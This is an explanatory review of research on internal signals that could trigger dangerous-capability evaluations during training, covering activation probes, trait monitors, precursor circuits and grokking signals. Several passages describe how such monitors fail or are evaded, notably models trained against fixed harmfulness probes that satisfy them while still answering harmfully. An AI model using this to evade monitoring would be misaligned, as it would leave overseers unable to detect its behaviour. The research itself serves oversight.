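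Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how to game a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could otherwise be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler cases would be harder to judge, such as a company switching to predicting several tokens at a time. They also think RL on today's pretrained models might produce a superhuman AI researcher, whatever the limit on loss. They still favour the proposal because it would slow development somewhat and companies could add to it later.

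Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If one model has a loss of 0.76 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, its total loss is 760. A rival that predicts the text equally well but splits it into 1,300 tokens has a loss of 0.58 per token, which is below Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 range even though the model is no more capable. Dividing the total loss by the text's length in characters or bytes solves this particular problem.

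Most of these objections matter less for a trigger that a developer uses on its own runs. The developer can keep the tokenizer and test text the same throughout, and if it wants to know when to run evaluations, it has no reason to distort the loss. That could change if each alarm paused training, because the team running the model would then benefit from a loss that looked worse than it was. Someone outside that team should choose the text and keep it out of the training data.

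Even if the developer is honest, pretraining loss still doesn't reflect progress from RL. A rule that triggered a full evaluation whenever OpenAI's loss fell by 0.02 would have done so about every eleven months at the old rate and every seven weeks at the new one, which is a sensible response to faster pretraining. But it would probably not have triggered any evaluations between GPT-4o and o3. Once RL begins, the developer has to rely on pass rates and short benchmarks, or find a signal inside the model that responds to both pretraining and RL.

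## Probes that read capability from a checkpoint's activations

A performance probe is a small model that predicts a checkpoint's test score using only the activations the checkpoint computes while reading the questions. The checkpoint doesn't write any answers, so a measurement takes minutes, and developers can repeat it during both pretraining and RL. The best published probes predict fairly well which questions a checkpoint will get right. Once the model has changed, they are less reliable at predicting how many it will get right, which is the number developers need to decide when to run a full evaluation. Probes also have to learn from examples of success, and there are almost none before a capability appears.

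### Building a performance probe

Liu and colleagues built their probes in four steps:

1. Run the real test on one checkpoint, with several attempts at each question.
2. Label each question with the share of attempts that succeeded, so six correct answers out of eight give a label of 0.75.
3. Train a small model to predict these labels from the checkpoint's activations.
4. Give the questions to a later checkpoint, feed its activations to the probe, and average the predicted success rates to estimate the score.

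The study used public checkpoints of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and of Apertus, an open Swiss model with 8 billion parameters. The six benchmarks for pretraining checkpoints tested general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, reasoning puzzles, and short programming tasks, with two benchmarks for programming.

The comparison covered four predictors. The loss fit is a straight line relating the loss on a question to the success rate. The linear probe fits one linear regression per layer and averages the results. The LoRA probe adds a few trainable weights inside the model and trains them so that the model outputs a success rate instead of text. The submodel probe is a small network with the same general design as a language model. It runs beside the main model and takes in the main model's activations layer by layer.

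The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Liu and colleagues counted a question as a success if at least half of the attempts were correct. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three successes, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two failures. The success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

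| Predictor, on Olmo 3 7B after 800,000 steps | Average AUROC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss fit | 0.58 | 0.150 |
| Linear probe | 0.58 | 0.142 |
| LoRA probe | 0.68 | 0.134 |
| Submodel probe | 0.79 | 0.105 |

The linear probe's scores varied by subject, from 0.73 on reasoning puzzles and 0.60 on general knowledge to 0.50 and 0.47 on the two sets of mathematics problems. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with linear probes on knowledge questions. In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other knowledge datasets better than the models' own stated confidence did. A linear probe may therefore be enough to predict whether a model will recall facts, but too simple for problems that take several steps. The submodel probe did better on mathematics, scoring 0.78 on both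 sets. Its highest score was 0.92 on one of the programming sets, although that test had only 64 problems.

The drop from about an hour to three minutes per checkpoint, a 16-fold saving, was for the 7-billion-weight base model. After post-training, when models write longer answers, the saving was 61-fold for the instruction-following version and 232-fold for the one that reasons at length. But building the probe took 8.4 hours for the base model, 38 for the instruction model and 115 for the reasoning model, mostly to generate answers to label. A developer has to test about nine to twelve checkpoints before the probe saves time overall.

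### Ranking questions and estimating the score

The submodel probe continued to rank well on later checkpoints. A probe trained after 200,000 steps of Olmo 3 7B had an AUROC of 0.75 at the end of pretraining. On the 32-billion-weight model, a probe from step 100,000 did almost as well at step 656,000 as one from step 600,000. The LoRA probe deteriorated much faster. Its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.57 over the 7-billion-weight run, probably because its added weights were fitted to model weights that kept changing.

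In post-training, probes reused on later checkpoints in the same stage had AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.75 on the instruction model and 0.78 to 0.81 on the reasoning model. Liu and colleagues trained new probes for each stage, so these results don't show that a pretraining probe would still work after RL starts.

Long reasoning makes prediction harder because success depends on what the model works out after reading the question. On the two hardest tests, a mathematics competition and graduate-level science, the reasoning model's probes scored only 0.61 to 0.71. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a similar problem with an open OpenAI model set to reason at length, where a linear probe scored 0.64 and a non-linear one 0.76. But the non-linear probe lost more accuracy than the linear one when predicting the exact success rate, so a more complex probe is not a dependable fix.

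A high AUROC also doesn't show that a probe predicts the model's overall score correctly. If the probe's predictions are all 30 points too low, the ranking is unchanged, so the AUROC can still be perfect. Liu and colleagues tested the level of the predictions separately by adding random noise to a checkpoint's weights, which made the model worse.

| Checkpoint | Actual average score | Predicted average score |
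|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 |
| With some noise | 0.459 | 0.504 |
| With more noise | 0.292 | 0.456 |

The prediction was within two points on the original checkpoint. After the heavier damage, the real score fell by 0.205 and the prediction by only 0.060, less than a third as much, while the AUROC stayed at about 0.76. If a probe underestimated growth to the same degree, a rise from 10% to 40% would look like a rise from 10% to 19%, and a trigger set at 25% would not fire. Learning changes a model differently from random noise, so the ratio of predicted to real change during training could be higher or lower.

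The Apertus results suggest the same weakness in an ordinary run. Between step 400,000 and the last checkpoint, the early probe's AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.74, but its squared error rose from 0.080 to 0.138. A new probe trained on the last checkpoint had a squared error of 0.109, so about half of the rise came from reusing the early probe and the rest from the last checkpoint being harder to predict.

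One possible reason is that the probes mostly learn which questions are hard. Hard questions stay harder than easy ones as a model improves, so the probes would still rank questions well even if their scores barely reflected the improvement. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* partly supports this, since it found that linear probes predicted how difficult humans find a question about as well as non-linear probes did.

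A developer can correct the level by running the real test on a small random sample of questions:

estimated score = mean prediction on all questions + mean of (actual − predicted) on the sample.

On the heavily damaged checkpoint, the sample would show that the predictions were about 0.16 too high. With 200 sampled questions and a squared error of 0.105, the standard error of the correction is √(0.105/200), or about 2.3 percentage points. The developer has to check during validation whether the corrected probe improves on the sample's own score.

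### Too few successes to learn from

All six of Liu and colleagues' pretraining benchmarks contain questions that the models could already answer, but a model will almost never succeed on questions that test a dangerous capability that hasn't appeared yet. If a model attempts each of 1,000 questions eight times and succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, the expected number of successes is 0.8. Nearly every label is then zero, so a probe that always predicted zero would have almost no error on this checkpoint, but it would still predict zero after the capability appeared.

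The developer could take the labels from easier tasks, or from a copy of the checkpoint fine-tuned until it sometimes succeeds. Easier tasks have the same weakness as in forecasting, because the probe would measure progress on them rather than on the dangerous task. Fine-tuning also changes the activations in ways unrelated to the capability, and the probe might learn to detect those changes instead.

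The format of the tests is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues predicted the outcome of single answers from the question alone. A hacking evaluation can run for millions of tokens, and its outcome depends on what the model finds in the target system and how it recovers from mistakes. Activations from the opening instructions can't contain information about files the model hasn't opened. A performance probe is therefore more plausible for individual steps, such as spotting the flaw in a given piece of code, than for the whole attack.

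### Recognising a subject

Another kind of probe is built to detect a concept, such as harmfulness, instead of predicting test results. The simplest version subtracts the average activation over harmless prompts from the average over harmful ones, then uses the resulting direction to score new prompts. It can be built from text about a dangerous task, without examples of the model succeeding at it, so it is tempting to use for capabilities that haven't appeared yet.

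A probe can score well even on a nearly untrained model. In Olmo 3 7B, a harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 at the start of training, when the weights are still nearly random. The two groups of prompts use different words, and even a random network gives different words different activations. When researchers reworded the test prompts to remove the shared vocabulary, the AUROC was only 0.6 to 0.8 at early checkpoints and rose over training. Adding the direction to the finished model's activations controllably changed its refusal rate only if the direction came from about step 100,000 or later.

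Anyone building a concept probe should therefore run it on the untrained model first. A high score there means the probe has picked up vocabulary or formatting. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the model can tell one subject from another, and a model can recognise a question about growing viruses without being able to answer it.

### Information the model has but doesn't use

A model can also give a wrong answer when the right one is present in its activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list of paired words, then some distracting text, then asked which word went with one of the items. By the end of training, a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion weights answered 61% of the questions correctly, while a linear probe on its activations found the right word 97% of the time. On the questions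 the model got wrong, the probe was right 95% of the time, compared with 17% for a random choice among the six listed words.

If that probe had been used as a trigger, it would have overstated what the model could do by itself. A developer still shouldn't dismiss such an alarm, because better elicitation might bring out the missing ability. When the researchers pushed the final model's activations towards the answer the probe had found, accuracy rose from 32% to 75% in one set of tests. At step 8,000, the same intervention slightly lowered accuracy. The probe chose the target each time, so some of the late gain came from the probe rather than the model.

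Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the probe's accuracy began to rise earlier in training than the model's and found no detectable difference, so the study gives little reason to expect the probe to provide advance warning. However, the probe was already above chance at the first checkpoint, so its accuracy may have started rising before their first measurement.

Probes did much worse when the answer wasn't written in the prompt. In a task where the model has to keep track of what is in several boxes, they recovered the original contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the current contents with only 0 to 0.29. This seriously limits their use as a capability trigger, since planning an attack depends on working things out and not just on recalling information from the prompt. However, probes did succeed on another task of this kind, following a variable through a short program.

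### Tracking traits during fine-tuning

Concept probes are more useful when researchers link the probes' readings to measured behaviour. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this for a known hazard in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations.

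They began with four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the model opposing instructions about its character and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts every ten steps and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. The monitor flagged a checkpoint if the predicted rate was above 6%.

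They tested it on 468 checkpoints from three datasets held out from its calibration. It missed four of the 217 checkpoints whose real rate was above 6% (1.8%) and raised five false alarms on the other 251 (2.0%). A monitor that used training loss missed 47%. The choice of traits also mattered. A monitor that used seven random directions missed 44%, and one that used seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 37%.

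The monitor also distinguished dangerous training from training in general. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on safe and dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, training on the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but the predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high.

Even so, the probe gave almost no warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired at the same checkpoint as the change in behaviour in 16, earlier in four and later in four, so the median lead time was zero. A developer could use it to decide when to run a full evaluation, but would usually not have the results before the behaviour appeared.

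These results concern what a model is inclined to do, and a capability monitor would be harder to calibrate. Nghiem and colleagues could produce as many dangerous examples as they needed by training models on bad advice. Misses rose to 7.6% when they recalibrated without any of the three harmful-advice datasets, and to 68% when they also left out the dangerous extreme-sports answers. The miss rate stayed low, at 1.9%, for only one model, which still had plenty of dangerous checkpoints in its calibration data. A developer that calibrates a capability monitor before any of its models has the capability would have even fewer dangerous examples than in the 68% case.

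The developer can't rely on a monitor from an earlier model either. One calibrated on the smaller models worked well on Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, but missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model of the same size. Recalibrating on the Qwen model's own data cut the miss rate to 16%. Changing the training method also led to misses. The original runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. On runs that updated all the weights, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of about 0.92, but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones at the old threshold. As with the performance probes, the ranking of checkpoints carried over better than the absolute scores.

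### Inputs the probe hasn't seen

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. One reason is that averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can hide a few suspicious tokens in a long prompt. Suppose a probe gives 20 suspicious tokens +5 each and every other token −1, and flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is +0.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same 20 tokens leave the average at about −0.99, so the probe does not flag it.

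Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text worked better on long inputs. Training on long prompts gave similar results but took more than ten times the resources. Problems with multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, were only partly solved. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities increasingly use long agent tasks, so a developer should check a probe on full-length transcripts before relying on it for such tasks.

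Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with a language model. They used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars were wide, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash on everything. Developers could use a probe in a similar way during training, running a full evaluation when its reading is clearly high and a short automated test when it is middling.

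### How probes go stale and how often to refit them

Training also changes a model's activations, so a probe can fail even on familiar questions. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the old probes on the new activations, in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

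Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, did little damage, with fewer than 4% of the probes losing 0.05 or more of AUROC. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% lost that much, depending on the method, and about one in seven ended with an AUROC below 0.70. Losses also varied by topic. Over all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those for refusal.

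The updated models' activations usually still contained the information. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a way to repair the old probes without labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In a separate test on 111 stale probes, every probe recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or returned to an AUROC above 0.70.

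That repair, which maps the new activations to resemble the old ones, is risky for a capability trigger because it could remove the change in the model that a performance probe is supposed to detect. Duan's probes classify prompts instead, and a prompt that contains a phone number still contains it after fine-tuning. For a capability trigger, refitting the probe on new test results is safer.

Probes can also lose accuracy during RL. Ravulapalli and Chadha used their paired-word test to follow a version of Olmo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of RL on programming tasks. The accuracy of a probe trained at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered about half of that loss, leaving accuracy at 0.792. The rest of the loss may reflect a change in the model, whose own accuracy on a harder version of the test also fell. This was a single run, and the researchers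 had not yet released all the data.

If a developer could tolerate a drop of 0.05 and the decline were steady, that run would have needed a new probe about every 800 steps. During pretraining, a probe used for ranking seems to last much longer, as long as the developer keeps correcting the level of its predictions with a scored sample. Duan advises rechecking probes after every fine-tune. Probes also need to be recalibrated for each new training stage or model.

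Frequent refitting uses up much of the time that probes save. Liu and colleagues needed 115 hours for a reasoning model, or nearly five days, which is about as long as the last RL runs for the first Olmo 3 release. A developer with more processors could label answers faster but would still pay for the computing. For a dangerous capability, each refit could also require part of the full evaluation that the probe was meant to postpone.

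### What happens when training targets the probe

A probe can also fail when a developer uses its score as a training signal. If the developer rewards the model for activations that the probe scores as harmless, the model can learn to produce those activations without changing its behaviour.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested training against probes on two models that comply with harmful requests and a third that sometimes lies under pressure. When the harmfulness probes stayed fixed, the models soon satisfied them completely but kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, harmful answers became much rarer, though garbled text often replaced them. With updated probes, the third model's honesty score also rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

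Probes trained from scratch on the finished models still detected both properties, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the figures for the original models. This is encouraging for anyone auditing such a model, but the experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters and fairly light training. Stronger training pressure might hide a property more thoroughly, and the study didn't test capabilities.

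The pressure can also be indirect. Liu and colleagues suggest using their probes to adjust the mix of training data during a run. A developer who did that with the trigger's own probe would be selecting data for its effect on the trigger. This might cause false alarms if the team wanted higher scores, or misses if it wanted to avoid a costly evaluation. The trigger should therefore have its own probe, which the training team doesn't use to make decisions. The developer should periodically compare this probe with one trained from scratch on fresh test results.

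## Circuits and other structural markers that form before a capability

A precursor is an internal structure that forms before a capability and that the capability depends on. Unlike a probe trained on a model's successes, it can give a warning before the model has ever succeeded at the task. Researchers have used a precursor to forecast when small models would learn to copy repeated patterns, with a lead time of about 15% of training. Most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor, which is the main obstacle to using this method for safety.

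### How the copying circuit works

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain attention heads arranged in layers. At each position in a text, an attention head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and brings in information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer. Take the text "Mrs Dalloway bought flowers. Mrs" and treat each word as one token:

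1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "Dalloway", it adds a record that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Mrs", with these records. The record at "Dalloway" matches, so that position gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the probability that the model will continue with "Dalloway".

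Without the previous-token head, the activations at "Dalloway" would hold no record of "Mrs", and the induction head would have nothing to match.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested whether in-context learning depends on induction heads by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, every position automatically receives information about the token before it. With this change, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never show, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research, point out that changing when the ability forms gives better evidence than switching off a head in a finished model, which would show only that the finished model uses the head.

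Induction heads and previous-token heads are easy to measure, because each can be scored in one forward pass. A researcher gives the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) defines the prefix-matching score as the average attention weight a head gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first copy. The previous-token score is the average attention weight a head gives to the token immediately before the current one.

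In public checkpoints, the previous-token head forms before the induction head, as expected. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that after 1.07 billion tokens of training, the best previous-token score in the Pythia models was 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the best induction score was 0.019. By the next checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93. The previous-token head also formed first in two generations of Olmo models. Public checkpoints are too far apart to measure the time between the two precisely, so Howe trained new models.

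### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds on an artificial language with repeated phrases. Another 15 runs could not learn to copy, because ten had no repetition in their data and five had only one layer. The alarm went off when a previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. Howe counted copying as learned once the model's advantage on repeated tokens reached 2 nats (about 7.4 times the probability on the correct token) in two consecutive tests.

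The runs acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, in almost exactly the order in which their alarms went off. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995), where 1 would mean identical order. The alarms preceded the ability by a median of 975 steps.

Training loss ranked the runs equally well (ρ = 0.977) when Howe chose the best loss threshold in hindsight. But its median lead time was only 50 steps, and in the worst case the loss crossed the threshold 25 steps after the capability had appeared. A rule that fires at the moment a capability appears can rank runs perfectly and still give no warning, so anyone judging a trigger needs the lead time as well as the correlation.

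Howe forecast emergence 975 steps after the alarm and used half the runs to set an interval around that forecast wide enough to contain about 90% of emergences. The intervals had a median width of 300 steps and contained the true time in all 15 of the other runs. Always guessing step 6,525, the midpoint of the range from earlier runs, would have been off by at most 875 steps. The precursor cut the maximum error roughly sixfold, although the midpoint guess was already within about 15% of the true time.

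Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new configurations. The first row of the table covers the original held-out runs, and the other three cover the blind tests.

| New in this test | Forecast of emergence | Runs inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | About 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
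| Different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | None |

The last test used a different rule because Howe had found that the interval between alarm and emergence changes with the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size, the amount of text behind each update, made it 2.35 times as long. The ratio of the alarm step to the emergence step was much more stable. Its median across 80 runs was 84.3%, which puts emergence at about 1.19 times the alarm step. A window of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step covers nearly the whole range in those runs.

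This proportional rule is more robust than the fixed interval but less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it forecasts emergence between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That range of 1,375 steps is more than four times as wide as the fixed interval and not much narrower than the 1,750 steps between the fastest and slowest of the original 30 runs. A developer who has already trained several models with the same settings would do better with a fixed interval fitted to those models.

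The lead time also grows with the time a capability takes to appear. Suppose the proportional rule held for another capability in a run as long as Olmo 3's 44.5 days of pretraining. If the capability appeared on the last day, the alarm would go off 4 to 12 days earlier, too late to finish a two-week evaluation before the capability appeared. If it appeared on day 10, the lead time would be one to three days. Induction would give almost no time to react. According to Barez and colleagues, it formed after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, and at Olmo 3's average pace 5 billion tokens take about an hour.

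### When the precursor is useful for something else

In Howe's first language, attending to the previous token helped with little except copying. Howe then designed a language in which the next token depended on the last two tokens instead of just the last one, so attending to the previous token was useful even without copying. In ten runs that could not learn to copy, the previous-token head formed anyway, and the alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

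Howe had predicted this failure and prepared a new rule, which raised an alarm only if the previous-token score and an early, partial improvement in copying both appeared in the same test. The rule produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that could learn to copy, it ranked the emergence times perfectly and gave a median lead time of 1,900 steps. Neither signal was good enough alone. The partial improvement briefly set off false alarms in two of ten runs, and in the first language it had almost no correlation with timing (ρ = −0.03).

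The combined rule needs a behavioural test at every checkpoint, so it is no longer a purely internal signal. That test is trivial for copying, but for a dangerous capability the developer would need a task on which partial progress is visible before success. If such a task exists, it may already be a reasonable trigger without measuring the circuit.

Ordinary text is probably more like the second language than the first. Knowing the previous token helps a model with many things besides copying, such as finishing a word that the tokenizer has split in two. Useful components tend to have several uses, so a developer should expect a precursor to form in some models that never acquire the capability, and should test for such cases.

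Howe, the sole author, tested one capability in small models trained on artificial languages, using one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before each test, but no third party held them. The final rules raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

### Other forecasts of the same ability

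Much of the timing can be forecast before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch and context sizes, where context size is the number of tokens in each training sequence. They found that induction heads began to form after U updates to the weights:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context size. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, U is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch would bring the heads forward to about 2,170 updates, but the model would have read 55% more text by then. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights.

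Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on when an attention pattern started. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learned to continue repeated sequences earlier, but they dated the first correct prediction, in models with as few as 14 million weights. A small model might form the attention head as early as a larger one but take longer to use it well.

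The formula gives the same date for all runs with the same settings, so it can't explain differences between seeds. It also fits runs that had already finished. A developer could use it to choose when to start watching for the previous-token head, then use its appearance to narrow the forecast.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tested the same precursor on public models. In five Pythia models, induction heads formed at about 1.241 times the step at which the previous-token head formed. Dong used that fixed ratio to forecast when induction heads would form in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. In an Olmo model, the ratio was 1.244. The similarity to Howe's ratio of 1.19 means little because the two studies used different thresholds for the precursor.

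Dong's forecasts were much more accurate than ones based on randomly chosen heads, which had an error of 42.5%. Predicting the same step for every model would have been a harder baseline to beat. That baseline might also have done well, because Howe found that five sets of Pythia checkpoints all acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens.

Dong presents these results as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues, who concluded that the timing of such abilities depends on the random seed. Both can be right, because the seed's effect may be unpredictable before a run starts but measurable from the precursor during the run.

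But changes to the training data can make the forecast wrong. In Dong's small-scale experiments, ordinary text alone did not produce the copying ability. Dong then mixed in passages of repeated tokens. With the smallest model, the ability appeared in none of 12 runs where these passages made up 26% or less of the mix, but in four of five runs at 28%. When Dong switched a run to a mix with more of these passages at a chosen step, copying usually followed within several hundred to about a thousand steps, although switching too late had no effect. The previous-token head had kept growing before copying appeared.

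A developer monitoring that head could have received an alarm, found no capability, and dismissed the alarm as false. The capability would have appeared soon after the data changed. Because mid-training changes the data mix sharply, a developer should treat an earlier unexplained alarm as unresolved when mid-training begins, and test the model again soon after the switch.

### Progress hidden inside grokking

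Grokking is an extreme case of delayed learning. A model gets every training example right early on, fails on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets those right too. Researchers like to study it because it happens in networks small enough to analyze in detail.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs, which it soon memorised, but it generalised to the rest only after around 10,000 passes through the data. They found that the finished network represented each number as a rotation around a circle, at five frequencies, and added numbers by combining their rotations.

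Nanda and colleagues could then measure this method separately from the memorised answers. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the rotation method works alone. Excluded loss is the loss when those five are removed, so it measures how much the network still depends on memorised answers. Both changed gradually before the scores on new examples jumped. The researchers call such quantities progress measures.

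The measures divided training into three phases. The network first memorised the answers, then built the rotation circuit. In the third phase, weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. The test score jumped in this last phase, after the circuit had formed, so a low score during the second phase would have hidden a mechanism that was nearly ready to work. This resembles the elicitation problem in larger models, where a capability can be present without showing up in the answers.

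But the researchers could not have used these measures to forecast the capability, because they first had to analyse the finished network to learn which five frequencies to measure in the earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues note that progress measures usually come about this way. A developer could reuse an old model's measure on a new one, but only if both models learn the task by the same method.

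Howe tried to turn such signals into forecasts on 466 grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on recognising handwritten digits. The results were much less encouraging than those for induction heads. A forecaster that combined several features worked well at first, with a median lead time of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalisation. It failed when Howe changed the training method so that the overall size of the weights no longer tracked progress. This change disrupted the features that had kept the forecaster's false alarms low. Thresholds fitted to either task also did not work on the other.

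On one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep the false-alarm rate at 5% or below. Some networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than successful ones did before their jump. This is the same problem as in Howe's second language, and it would be easy to overlook in a study of only successful runs.

Howe's spectral probe gave the most impressive early result, a lead time of 34,200 steps in initial validation, but it also failed a confirmation test on new runs. The probe summarises how strongly a network's values vary in different directions, and it needs no labelled answers. In the confirmation test, it raised false alarms where the network had learned the wrong structure. It was mostly detecting Howe's changes to the training method rather than the approach of generalisation.

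### Signals that need no known circuit

The failure of that probe matters because a signal that required no knowledge of the circuit would be far more useful for safety. Several other groups have proposed such signals.

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They removed the smooth trend from the training loss and measured how much it oscillated over the first 400 steps. The combinations with strong early oscillations were similar to those with high accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps. The measurement takes almost no compute, but it predicts only whether a network will generalise, not when. High learning rates can also increase the oscillations without leading to grokking.

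Another proposed signal is how much the order of training updates affects a network's weights. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, updated a network on two batches in turn, repeated the updates in reverse order from the same starting point, and compared the resulting weights. The order would make no difference if the loss changed at a constant rate in every direction, so a growing difference means that the loss surface has become more curved. The difference rose well before the network generalised in 11 of the 12 successful runs on a task of translating commands into actions, and in all 15 on a task of tracking nested brackets.

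For the first task, Xu fitted the warning's lead time as 0.149·t^1.18 steps, where t is the step at which the network generalises. This gives about 7,800 steps for t = 10,000. But for any t above about 39,000, the formula places the warning before the start of training, and Xu's slowest run took about 115,000 steps, so the formula can't predict lead times in general. Only two of the 29 runs failed to generalise, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. A second signal, based on how concentrated the weight changes were, came before generalisation on the bracket task and after it on the command task.

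Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal based on clusters. A simple clustering model runs alongside training and describes the network's activations without affecting them. At first, all its cluster centres can sit at the same point. Once its precision β, which measures how tight the clusters are, exceeds a critical value, that arrangement becomes unstable and the centres tend to separate. The critical value is

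β_c = 1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. The signal is the ratio β/β_c, and a ratio above 1 means that the activations have enough structure to split into groups.

This ratio fails as an alarm for grokking. It passed 1 between steps 34 and 60 in all 15 runs, including three without weight decay that had still not generalised after 50,000 steps. The other runs generalised about a thousand to tens of thousands of steps later. Yang can forecast the delay fairly well from the strength of the weight decay, but the developer sets that value and knows it without measuring anything.

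The ratio may be more useful for detecting that a model has changed. In image networks, it responded to two changes in the training method after 2 passes through the data, while the accuracy of the clusters took about 10. One altered network reached 25% accuracy and the other 70%, compared with 55% for the normal network, so the ratio did not show whether a change was good or bad. A trigger can work without that information if it is only meant to detect that an old evaluation is out of date. Yang ran each condition once and chose the thresholds afterwards, so the lead time of 8 passes is only a first indication.

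The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function. It describes how quickly the set of nearby weights that perform about as well as a checkpoint shrinks as the allowed difference in loss, ε, gets smaller. The volume of that set is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC, so halving ε leaves a quarter of the volume if λ = 2 and about a thousandth if λ = 10. A higher LLC means that fewer nearby settings work equally well, which suggests that the network has learned something more complex.

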